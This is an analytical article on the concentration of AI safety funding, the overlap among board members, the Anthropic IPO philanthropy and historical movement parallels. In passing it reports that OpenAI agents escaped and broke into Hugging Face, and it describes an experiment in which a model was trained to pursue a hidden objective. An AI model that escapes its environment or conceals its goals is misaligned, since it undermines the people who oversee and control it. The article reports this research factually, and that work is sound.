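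If MATS lost its main funder, it might not close immediately, since a grant can cover several years and the program may have savings. But it would probably have to cut most of its places, and the nonprofits that recruit its alumni would lose a source of staff just as some of them lost funding too. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, is in a similar position. Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the total value of donations listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*, which covers donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. But companies and governments also pay Epoch for research, a source of income that MATS lacks.

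Coefficient Giving shows no sign of wanting to stop funding MATS. It gave $250,000 in 2019 to the project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows, and Berger describes the program in his letter as one of the funder's best early bets. He also disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager after a decade at Uber. This is a personal tie to a grantee, though her background also seems to make her the kind of experienced outsider that people in the field say they want.

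### How a funder shapes the field without giving orders

A nonprofit that gets 96% of its donations from one source has good reason to guess what that source wants. If its staff have two ideas, they may propose only the one they think the funder would prefer, so the funder can influence their work without giving instructions or rejecting anything. One adviser to wealthy donors recalls strategy meetings in which people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. To find out how common this is, someone could ask grantees in confidence what they would work on if they had five years of guaranteed income.

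Smaller donors also follow Coefficient Giving's lead, partly because they can't investigate many proposals themselves. By the digest's estimates, it has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, nearly two-thirds of the staff at all 11 funders. New donors won't necessarily spread these decisions among more people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years, but that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers. The essay is a recruitment pitch for Coefficient Giving, so it may overstate the shortage.

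A refusal can do more damage than the lost grant if other donors take it as a judgment of quality. They would often be wrong to do so, because Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep rejecting many good proposals. By early 2025, Good Ventures had also stopped funding whole categories of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI could be sentient, and rationalist organizations such as LessWrong and MIRI. Donors therefore can't judge MIRI's next paper by Good Ventures' refusal to fund MIRI. Coefficient Giving has told outside donors that it can usually find them AI safety projects two to five times as cost-effective as the least cost-effective ones Good Ventures would fund. Such projects would be rare if other donors had already filled the gaps that Good Ventures leaves.

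The field's largest donor also stopped funding MIRI and LessWrong, two of the founding network's oldest members. This complicates the charge of insularity, although outsiders did not gain control of the money.

In his letter, Berger warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. He also wanted his staff to take responsibility for solving large problems, and admitted that the two aims conflict. Since then, Coefficient Giving has become more active. It encourages grantees to propose larger plans and looks for founders to start organizations it thinks should exist. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

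Fast funding decisions can help outsiders. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation, and few universities could have moved so fast. But this speed also means that one or two people can decide which outsiders get an institute before anyone else in the field has heard of the idea.

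### Two funders or one twice as big

In July 2026, the adviser who recalled those strategy meetings argued that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as big. A nonprofit that one turned down could apply to the other, a scandal at one would not threaten the whole field, and each could specialize, since assessing a $100,000 grant to a new group takes different skills from assessing a $100 million one. Donors already know the harm that losing a large funder can do, because people had left jobs expecting money from the FTX Future Fund before it collapsed.

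An invented example shows when a second funder helps. A funder receives 100 sound proposals and 100 harmful ones, such as projects that would mainly make AI more dangerous. It approves 60 of the sound ones and 10 of the harmful ones. With twice the budget, it could give each winner more but would still make the same mistakes. A second funder, which is equally accurate but judges independently, then considers every proposal the first rejected.

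| | Sound projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 60 | 10 |
| Two funders with independent opinions | 84 | 19 |
| Two funders who always agree | 60 | 10 |

With the second funder, 24 more sound projects and 9 more harmful ones get funded. The benefit outweighs the harm unless the average harmful project does more than about 2.7 times as much damage as a sound one does good. People who fear that a single blunder could be catastrophic may think it does. This is a version of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each act alone and the most optimistic of them may go ahead with something that all the others rightly rejected.

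There are other arguments for a single expert funder. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might take them from the existing one and leave both weaker. Its early grants would probably be worse. Two funders would duplicate each other's investigations and sometimes fund the same thing by accident. If the new foundation hired from the same circle, the field would have these problems and end up in the last row of the table.

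The adviser accepted most of these drawbacks for the sake of a stronger field later. In response to the unilateralist's curse, the adviser argued that a handful of funders who consult each other are safer than a lone funder, who has no peer to talk them out of a mistake. That is a good argument as long as the funders do consult each other and don't start to think alike. The adviser also suggested hiring from outside EA, for instance from the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who had recently lost their jobs.

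The argument was weaker on capacity. The adviser doubted that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year, but Coefficient Giving's AI grants more than doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. This growth doesn't show whether it chose its grants well. The adviser also runs a small fund and advises donors for a living, and so stands to gain if donors spread their money around.

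Others propose regranting, in which a donor gives several people their own grant budgets. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* credits Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Kidd and two others with the first $143,000 for Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Regranting spreads decisions among more people, but Hubinger and Kidd are both insiders in the field.

### What changed with the name

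Coefficient Giving presented its new name as a sign that it now works with many donors. Open Philanthropy had mostly acted as Good Ventures' outsourced staff, as Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) acknowledges. Some of the change was real and had begun before the new name:

| | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Other donors gave over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025 | Good Ventures supplied most of the total, which passed $1 billion in 2025 |
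| Staff | The team that works with donors grew from 2 people to 10 | Several senior grantmakers have worked on AI risk there for many years |
| Decisions | Donors can join a fund for one cause or approve grants themselves | Coefficient Giving's staff still choose most of the grants |
| Openness | Each fund has its own page and list of featured grants | The foundation no longer publishes notes on nearly every conversation with experts, a practice it had given up earlier |

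The figures for other donors are a poor guide to AI funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* reports that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly to global health. The two large shared funds at the time of the announcement covered lead poisoning and economic growth. Good Ventures' share of the AI money is therefore probably higher than its share of the total.

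In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) invited inquiries from anyone who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year, which could eventually bring in wealthy people with their own views on AI. Neither announcement mentions grantees or independent experts having any role in decisions.

Berger writes that almost all of the foundation's leadership team was new by early 2025, and that three of its longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left during the year. He also planned to hire about 70 people in 2026. New staff could change which grants the foundation makes, but whether they come from outside the founding network will matter more than their number.

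The new arrangement is less open in one respect. The foundation used to have a single database of grants, and now each fund features its own. The digest could not determine how much Coefficient Giving had spent on AI grants it doesn't publish. This makes it harder for outsiders to check how the field's largest donor uses its money.

### Money from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's share listing on November 19, 2026, could lead to donations far larger than even Coefficient Giving's. The company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If 1% of that went to AI safety each year, the field would receive about $1.1 billion annually, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The founders have not said how they will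 divide the money among causes, and their promises are not legally binding.

Employees will have money to give too, though many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave early hires an unusual incentive to donate, adding three dollars for every dollar they gave. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, about half of its staff take part in donation matching. Shareholders bear part of the cost of Anthropic's charitable commitments, which the company disclosed to prospective investors (Weinberg, *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*).

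Anthropic itself plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. That would be about $75 billion at the listing's valuation of $1.5 trillion, but safety nonprofits may receive little of it. Olson reports that Anthropic will own the fund outright, has suggested using it to address AI's effects on jobs, and will keep doing its AI safety research inside the company. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

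Moskovitz is more directly connected to existing grantees. He and Tuna were among Anthropic's earliest investors, and he was a nonvoting observer on its board. According to the Times article shared by Jacobine, the investment was expected to be worth billions. He and Tuna have promised to spend the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, so Good Ventures' grantees could receive much of any gain, whether or not the foundation owns the shares.

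Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, announced in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) took part. The grantmakers associated with those four investors gave about 85% of the money in the digest's 2025 list, mostly because Coefficient Giving's share is so large. The announcement doesn't show who still owns shares, but Anthropic's backers were linked to its potential critics long before the listing.

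Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and the person behind Coefficient Giving had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. A suspicious reader might expect Redwood to be too hard on OpenAI or too easy on Anthropic, though there is no evidence that it was either.

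The charge also comes from inside AI safety. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. AI Frontiers published the essay on the day of the listing. The outlet is linked to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has written a similar attack there. The center competes with EA-funded groups for donors and influence, so the essay is partly one safety organization's ally criticizing others, though that doesn't make Williams wrong.

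The people involved may handle these conflicts honestly. Sources told Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, that they generally do, although Transformer's essay adds that the ties create the appearance of a conflict regardless. Moskovitz offers some support for this view, since he has said publicly that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too quickly for society to control. An investor trying to protect the share price would be unlikely to say that. But a nonprofit with one funder is less free to criticize Anthropic than he is, because it has to guess how much criticism that funder will accept.

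A more practical reply is that donors can sell their shares. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares, and one of its grantees publishes a finding that cuts the price by 20%. The foundation loses $200 million. If it had already sold the shares and held cash, it would have lost nothing. In the months before Anthropic employees can sell, people who hope for their donations may hesitate to publish bad news about the company.

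Selling the shares would not change what the donors believe. People who built Anthropic or joined it early tend to think that a careful company should develop powerful AI and make it safe through research. One worry on the EA Forum is that they will therefore fund technical research and not campaigns for a pause, which would hurt their former employer and which many of them think mistaken. Seven founders could set up seven foundations and still approve the same projects, like the two funders in the table who always agree. The new money would reduce the field's dependence on a few people's judgment only if some of the donors hired grantmakers who disagree with them about Anthropic and let those grantmakers decide.

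## Boards, shared staff and the choice of research topics

Even donors who disagree with one another mostly give to organizations that already have directors, staff and research plans. The founding network can keep its influence through those directors, staff and plans long after outsiders have become the majority of the field.

Board seats are the most formal way for a founding network to keep control of an organization. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors usually choose their own successors, and they can hire or dismiss the chief executive. At the Larkspur Institute, an invented example, the founding network kept control this way after most of the researchers were outsiders.

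People who move between funders and grantees have a more personal kind of influence. A grantmaker who used to work at a research group knows whom to call there for an opinion, and a researcher who used to be a grantmaker knows what kind of proposal gets funded.

If the people who mentor fellows, review grants and hire graduates think a subject matters, a newcomer who wants a job will study it, and may be mentoring others in it a few years later. This can happen without anyone being in charge of the choice of topics.

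### Six boards

The table covers six well-known nonprofits that work mainly on the risks or governance of advanced AI and name directors on their websites. A director counts as connected if they have worked for, helped run or received money from an EA or rationalist organization or funder that existed before 2022, not counting the board seat itself. The count is based on well-known jobs and grants, so a full search of every director's career could only raise the numbers.

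| Organization | Directors | Connected | Through |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Emma Abele, Adam Gleave | 2 of 2 | Alignment Research Center (Abele), Open Philanthropy fellowship (Gleave) |
| FAR.AI | Sawyer Bernath, Lawrence Chan, Adam Gleave | 3 of 3 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (Bernath), Redwood Research (Chan), Gleave as above |
| GovAI, an AI policy institute | Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Helen Toner | 4 of 4 | Bostrom's Oxford institute (Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh), the EA charity Effective Ventures (McCauley), Open Philanthropy (Toner) |
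| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark | 1 of 5 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) |
| MIRI | Blake Borgeson, Edwin Evans, Anna Salamon, Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 3 of 5 | Jobs at MIRI (Salamon, Soares, Yudkowsky) |
| Epoch AI | Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson, María de la Lama, Jaime Sevilla | 2 of 4 | Open Philanthropy (Cotra, Davidson) |

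Most of the names come from *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, GovAI's *Team*, the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* and MIRI's *Team*. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists four people separately from the staff, apparently as the board. METR's board may have more than two members, since the count includes only those identified as members on METR's pages *Adam Gleave* and *Emma Abele*.

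At least 14 of the 22 directors (64%) are connected, and the other eight are not really outsiders. Four of them founded FLI with Tallinn in 2014, and MIRI's *Our Team* page listed one of the four, Krakovna, as an adviser in 2024. Two help run Epoch AI, which gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient Giving. The last two are directors of MIRI, which is unlikely to have chosen people new to its ideas.

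Of the 15 possible pairs among the six boards, only METR and FAR.AI share a director, Gleave. There are more overlaps among smaller groups. Gleave's *Adam Gleave* also lists seats for him at the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI. Kidd, who directs MATS, is also on the London board and advises at least three other organizations. In 2024, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, Redwood's board chair was also running Constellation, which handles applications for several of the fellowships.

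A director shared by two organizations owes a duty to both and can hear the plans of both. If METR and FAR.AI applied for the same grant, Gleave, a director of both, would have a conflict of interest at each. Sharing a director does not prove that the two act together. Gleave has one of three votes at FAR.AI, and he might use what he knows to keep the two from duplicating work. Showing joint control would require minutes in which he won a decision at one organization for the benefit of the other.

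The small number of shared directors is also weak evidence that the field is not insular, because directors who have never sat on a board together can still have learned what matters in AI safety from the same few employers. Gleave's career is an example. According to the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*, an Open Philanthropy fellowship funded him during his doctorate, and in September 2025 the same foundation recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI (Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the grant).

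### METR's staff and its rules on independence

METR is an example of how staff connect these organizations even when they share no directors. Cotra, formerly of Coefficient Giving, now works at METR and apparently serves on Epoch AI's board. Jean-Stanislas Denain was a senior researcher at Epoch AI in the spring of 2026 and had joined METR by November. Ryan Greenblatt came to METR from Redwood. Jide Alaga, a policy researcher at METR, came from GovAI and is still an affiliate there. Another GovAI affiliate, Michael Aird, directs the AI program at Longview, whose pooled funds support METR.

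Transformer reports that Christiano, whose research center started METR, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. It also reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends or partners at an AI company or in the same office. That may be an exaggeration, but METR's job is to judge companies where such friends work.

METR has unusually strict funding rules. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones. The second rule will lose it donations when Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete, includes Longview, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund but not Coefficient Giving. METR also promises to disclose, in each assessment of a company, any conflict of interest it could not remove.

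METR accepts large amounts of free model use from AI companies and depends on them for access to unreleased models. A company that disliked a report could hurt METR more by refusing access next time than any donor could by withholding money. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with companies and its funding as well as technical details. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they use codenames. This should stop gossip from reaching a friend at a rival company, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether friendship influenced a result.

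In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal, done under nondisclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. An organization that wanted to flatter its partners or itself would have let people keep calling the work an audit. The evidence shows that METR belongs to the founding network, but gives little reason to think that this has softened its findings.

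### Outsiders on the Anthropic and OpenAI boards

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are meant to balance stockholders' interests against the public's.

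At least three of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust came from effective altruism (EA) or the founding network. They were Paul Christiano; Zach Robinson, who ran an EA charity; and the chair, Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. Later appointees came from elsewhere. Richard Fontaine has spent his career in national security, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, is a former justice of the California Supreme Court. But existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so people from the network had a say in which outsiders joined. The original design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

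Sam Altman's removal as chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023 is better evidence of how much power a board seat gives. Toner and McCauley, now directors of GovAI, were then directors of OpenAI and voted with two colleagues to remove him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The directors had said he was not consistently candid with them, so the vote was not simply about safety. Still, the four directors who voted to remove Altman, including two with ties to the founding network, had the legal power to do so, and employees and investors without that power got the decision reversed.

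OpenAI's nonprofit foundation now controls the company, and the two have separate boards. The foundation's directors include Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, according to Inside Philanthropy. Both sit on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require fixes or delays before OpenAI releases a model. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor, chairs the committee. Christiano joined it when he joined the foundation's board, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

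Christiano is in the minority on a board made up mostly of people from technology, academia and government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge AI developers by behavior that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the relevant evidence would be a release that the committee delays against management's wishes.

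### Why so many people study mechanistic interpretability

Around 2020, Olah's group at OpenAI was among the few trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. Within a few years, mechanistic interpretability had its own fellowship mentors and grants, and interpretability of all kinds made up about a third of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Saphra and Wiegreffe, quoted in Transformer, drily explained the appeal of mechanistic interpretability to academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

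In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label. Simpler probes were better at recognizing harmful requests. Late that year the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward methods that help with specific practical problems.

Hendrycks, who attributed the subject's popularity to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, has interests of his own. In 2023 he and his colleagues proposed a competing approach, in which researchers study broad patterns in a model's activity instead of its smallest parts. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) lists him as an adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though for a symbolic salary of $1 and no shares. The new president of his Center for AI Safety came from xAI.

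If he is right, the topic should have spread first where those leaders and grantmakers had influence, and before it proved useful. The early history fits this fairly well. Olah's move to Anthropic, the forum posts and the first fellowships all came when researchers could explain small pieces of a model but could not yet use that work to make a product safer.

The rival explanation is that interpretability spread because it worked. The best evidence is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, partly with interpretability tools, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams could also search the model's training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. It also took place after interpretability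 was already popular.

Cost probably mattered too. A student can study the internals of a small open model on one computer but cannot afford to train a leading one. That would have made interpretability attractive to newcomers whatever Anthropic's leaders thought of it.

Hendrycks's explanation is therefore the better one for the early growth, when there were few practical results to attract anyone. It is much worse at explaining DeepMind's retreat, in which a team that had championed the subject tested one of its favorite tools, found that a simpler one did better, and changed its plans. The founding network's tastes could put a topic on the agenda, but they did not stop DeepMind from changing its approach.

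### The accusation of a coordinated campaign

Some critics allege deliberate coordination as well as shared tastes. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The article appeared on October 29 in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper.

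OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the agents' escape on July 21. Two days later, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. On July 28, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for a slowdown in automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, openly helped organize it.

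| Person or group | What Wang documents | What Wang infers |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight | EA Forum account since 2015, a talk at an EA conference in 2016, a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025 | Guidelight serves the EA movement |
| Steven Adler, a leader of Guidelight | Work at the Roots of Progress Institute, a donation to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic supports | He is part of the same effort as Anthropic |
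| Encode | Support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Its EA-linked donors helped shape the campaign |
| Lieu and Obernolte | Anthropic is among the largest sources of donations to their campaigns | The donations are connected to their bills |

Hedley has long-standing ties to EA. The other links are weaker. Wang mentions $17.9 million that Longview received from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley arrived. Adler's donation shows that he and Anthropic wanted some of the same candidates to win. Campaign donor lists usually include employees' personal gifts, which a company doesn't direct.

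None of this shows premeditation. Organizing a letter within a week takes coordination, and the nonprofits signed it. Obernolte's bill existed before the incident, but politicians often wait for a news event before pushing a bill they already have. To show premeditation, Wang would need messages or plans from before July 21 in which these people agreed on what to do.

Wang's other example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with human survival. Goertzel (2026) had already argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon feared AI long before he worked at an AI company and that EA contacts helped him publicize his departure. If so, the story of an ordinary programmer who suddenly recognized the danger is misleading. But Goertzel thought the fear was sincere, and Coxon left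 two months before he would have received his shares.

Hedley, Adler, Guidelight and Encode are not known to have replied publicly to the article. Others had already answered similar accusations. Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting such stories to keep AI unregulated, but granted that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism too. Three weeks after Wang's article, Williams made nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists were too close to the AI industry to stop it.

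In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander addressed a related theory, that AI companies invented the danger for their own benefit. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. The survey isn't evidence of who planned what in July, but it makes it easier to believe that 1,300 employees signed the letter because they agreed with it.

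## How earlier movements and expert fields professionalized

Long before AI safety existed as a field, critics suspected a few well-funded people of manufacturing public demand. In the early 1960s, while Congress considered public health insurance for the elderly, the American Medical Association claimed that old people were not complaining about their medical care. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, created a lobbying group that organized old people to ask for the insurance. Many of them needed the money, but they had not started the campaign. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) used this episode to argue that sociologists had misunderstood where movements come from.

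### Two theories

McCarthy and Zald assumed that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, and asked who had the money, time and skill to organize it. Most sociologists at the time instead explained a movement by its members' grievances. McCarthy and Zald were especially interested in "conscience constituents", people who support an organization but would not benefit directly if it succeeded, such as white northerners who gave money to civil rights groups in the South.

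Their theory predicts that as an organization's income grows, it hires more full-time staff, because lobbying, accounting and fundraising need specialists. It also predicts that as the whole movement grows, people can make careers in it by moving between its organizations, universities and government agencies, usually among groups with similar goals. Because groups compete for the same donors, new ones in a crowded field should choose narrower aims to stand out. When the money comes from distant supporters, the theory expects the people the movement is meant to help to lose influence, because the staff no longer need their work and recruit them mainly for strategic purposes, such as showing politicians that people are angry.

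The two sociologists drew mostly on American organizations of the left. *Soc 924*, a graduate reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls some of their hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. Their prediction about careers fits AI safety well, since people there move easily between funders, research groups and government. Their idea of a conscience constituent fits badly, because a donor who expects AI to kill everyone would benefit from preventing it as much as anyone else. It fits present harms better, as when a wealthy donor pays for research on software that wrongly denies people welfare benefits.

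Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so similar. *The iron cage revisited*, which DiMaggio and Powell published in 1983 and reprinted in 2000, describes three kinds of pressure:

- Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on. If a funder wants every grantee to report its results in one way, they will probably all start counting the same things.
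- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. The founders of a new fellowship who don't know how to choose fellows may copy MATS.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who trained in the same programs bring the same idea of good work to every employer.

On this theory, a field could recruit physicists, lawyers and former officials and still become more uniform, because they would all learn the same habits as they entered it. DiMaggio and Powell also expected the concentration of resources to affect how alike organizations become. McCarthy and Zald would expect a new AI safety donor with different tastes to give rise to different organizations. DiMaggio and Powell give a reason to doubt this, since those organizations might still hire the same fellows and copy the same procedures.

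### Abortion rights and the arrival of career staff

Activists founded NARAL, now called Reproductive Freedom for All, in 1969 to repeal American abortion laws. Four years later, the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* gave them much of what they wanted, and supporters became harder to mobilize. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* recounts how NARAL adopted more formal procedures and relied more on professionals, which helped it survive, lobby and go to court. Local volunteers kept protecting clinics, and opponents' attacks gave them a reason to stay involved.

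*Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, summarizes Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study comparing abortion-rights organizations over time. Staggenborg distinguished the entrepreneurs who start organizations from the professionals who maintain them and make careers in the movement. Professionals tended to introduce formal procedures, such as membership lists and voting rules. These procedures kept organizations stable when conditions were bad and made coalitions easier to form, but the organizations also moved toward more conventional tactics.

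That stability may have had a drawback. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) associates professionalization with less innovation in tactics and strategy, and attributes more innovation to the antiabortion movement's lone activists. The association doesn't show which came first, since organizations that already preferred lobbying to protest had more reason to hire lobbyists. New tactics also aren't always good. Opponents of abortion blocked clinic entrances, and some murdered doctors and clinic staff.

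Researchers also disagree about how paid staff affect volunteers. Kleidman (1994) reviewed studies of several movements and found that professionals sometimes inhibit or erode volunteer work, but this was only one of three patterns.

At one AI safety organization, a new employee had to track down former staff to learn how it had made decisions. Organizations like this might gain a good deal from the procedures Staggenborg described, but their funding differs from NARAL's. The abortion-rights side relied on contributions from people across the country, so one dissatisfied member could do little to NARAL by refusing to renew. Many AI safety nonprofits would have to close a program if a single foundation stopped funding them.

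### Foundation money and the civil rights movement

Four nonprofit groups provided most of the civil rights movement's leadership, according to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023). One of them, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, worked through black ministers who were willing to take part and recruit their parishioners. Foundations later gave large sums to the movement, and historians still argue about whether the money helped or tamed it.

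In 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of protests with records of funding. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture, they found that protest came first and outside money followed. Most of the money went to moderate groups, especially after the mid-1960s, and it declined after 1973, once the disruption had subsided. Some donors funded militant groups, apparently because they wanted to support them. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money had "channeled" organizations in a moderate direction, though it did not seem to distract the movement from the more militant Black Power agenda.

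Funding can shift a movement toward its moderate groups without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a moderate group and a militant group each spend $100,000 a year, and a foundation gives the moderates another $300,000. The moderates' share of the spending rises from 50% to 80%.

*Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes a study of the years 1953 to 1990 that found foundation support was "overwhelmingly reactive" to protest. But the article also mentions two foundations that began supporting voter education work in 1953 at the Highlander Center, a training school in Tennessee. Rosa Parks attended a workshop there in the summer of 1955, a few months before her arrest set off the Montgomery bus boycott. Highlander is a rare early example of something like AI safety's field-building, in which donors paid to train people before there was a mass movement for them to join.

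Militant groups may have helped moderate ones raise money. In 1984 Herbert Haines found that moderate groups' income had grown as other groups became more radical, and argued that the threat of disruption had made donors more generous to the moderates. A general rise in philanthropy does not explain this growth well, because American foundations' reported grants roughly doubled between 1962 and 1969, to $677 million, while their grants for "social participation", which included civil rights groups, grew about fifteenfold, to $54.9 million. The money was also very concentrated. Greater Diversity's *Funding a Social Movement* reports that the Ford Foundation supported dozens of civil rights groups in the late 1960s but gave by far the largest grants to two organizations.

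### How the NAACP changed its subject

A funder can also persuade an organization to work on something else. The best-documented case is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which black and white reformers founded in 1909. For its first two decades, it prioritized stopping lynching and mob violence. Its secretary said in 1916 that all a black American wanted was "a chance to live without a rope around his neck." After 1930, the NAACP became known for its legal campaign against segregated schools.

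In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis (2019) attributes much of the NAACP's shift from lynching to education to the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund. By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money and had no other large donor in prospect for its work on lynching. The Garland Fund offered the NAACP the largest donation it had ever received, on the condition that it work on education. A joint committee, structured in the Fund's favor, supervised the money. Francis uses the term "movement capture" for private funders using their money to shape the agenda of an organization that badly needs it. She expects it to happen most when an organization is young, funders are few or its finances are unstable.

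Francis read both organizations' archives, including the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940, and tracked how often the board discussed violence, labor, education and voting. Minutes can show when the agenda changed, but not why. The letters between the two organizations are better evidence of the reasons because they record what each side wanted before the money arrived. Hardly any such correspondence is public in AI safety.

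There are other explanations for the shift. A Senate filibuster had defeated the NAACP's anti-lynching bill in 1922, which gave the group's leaders their own reason to try the courts. They kept lobbying for such a law in the 1930s, so they had not simply dropped the subject. The leadership of funder and grantee also overlapped, since the NAACP's James Weldon Johnson sat on the Garland Fund's board. Francis makes a good case that the Fund changed the NAACP's priorities, but a weaker case that they would have stayed the same without it.

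The campaign that the Fund preferred led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation. Even when a funder's influence produces an excellent result, the funder, rather than the people in danger, may have decided which problem came first.

### Nanotechnology without its founder

The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea of nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined tiny machines called assemblers that would build almost anything by putting molecules in place one at a time. He also warned that self-copying machines might multiply out of control. That year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology. Like the founders of AI safety, they worked mostly outside universities and worried about a technology that had not been built.

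Chemists, physicists and materials scientists had meanwhile learned to study and move individual atoms. In 2000 President Bill Clinton proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative with a first-year budget of about half a billion dollars. The program defined its subject mainly by size, so it could fund better coatings, electronics and drugs as well as anything resembling an assembler. Researchers could join it without reading Drexler, and many had good reason to avoid him, because his warnings could frighten the public and endanger their grants.

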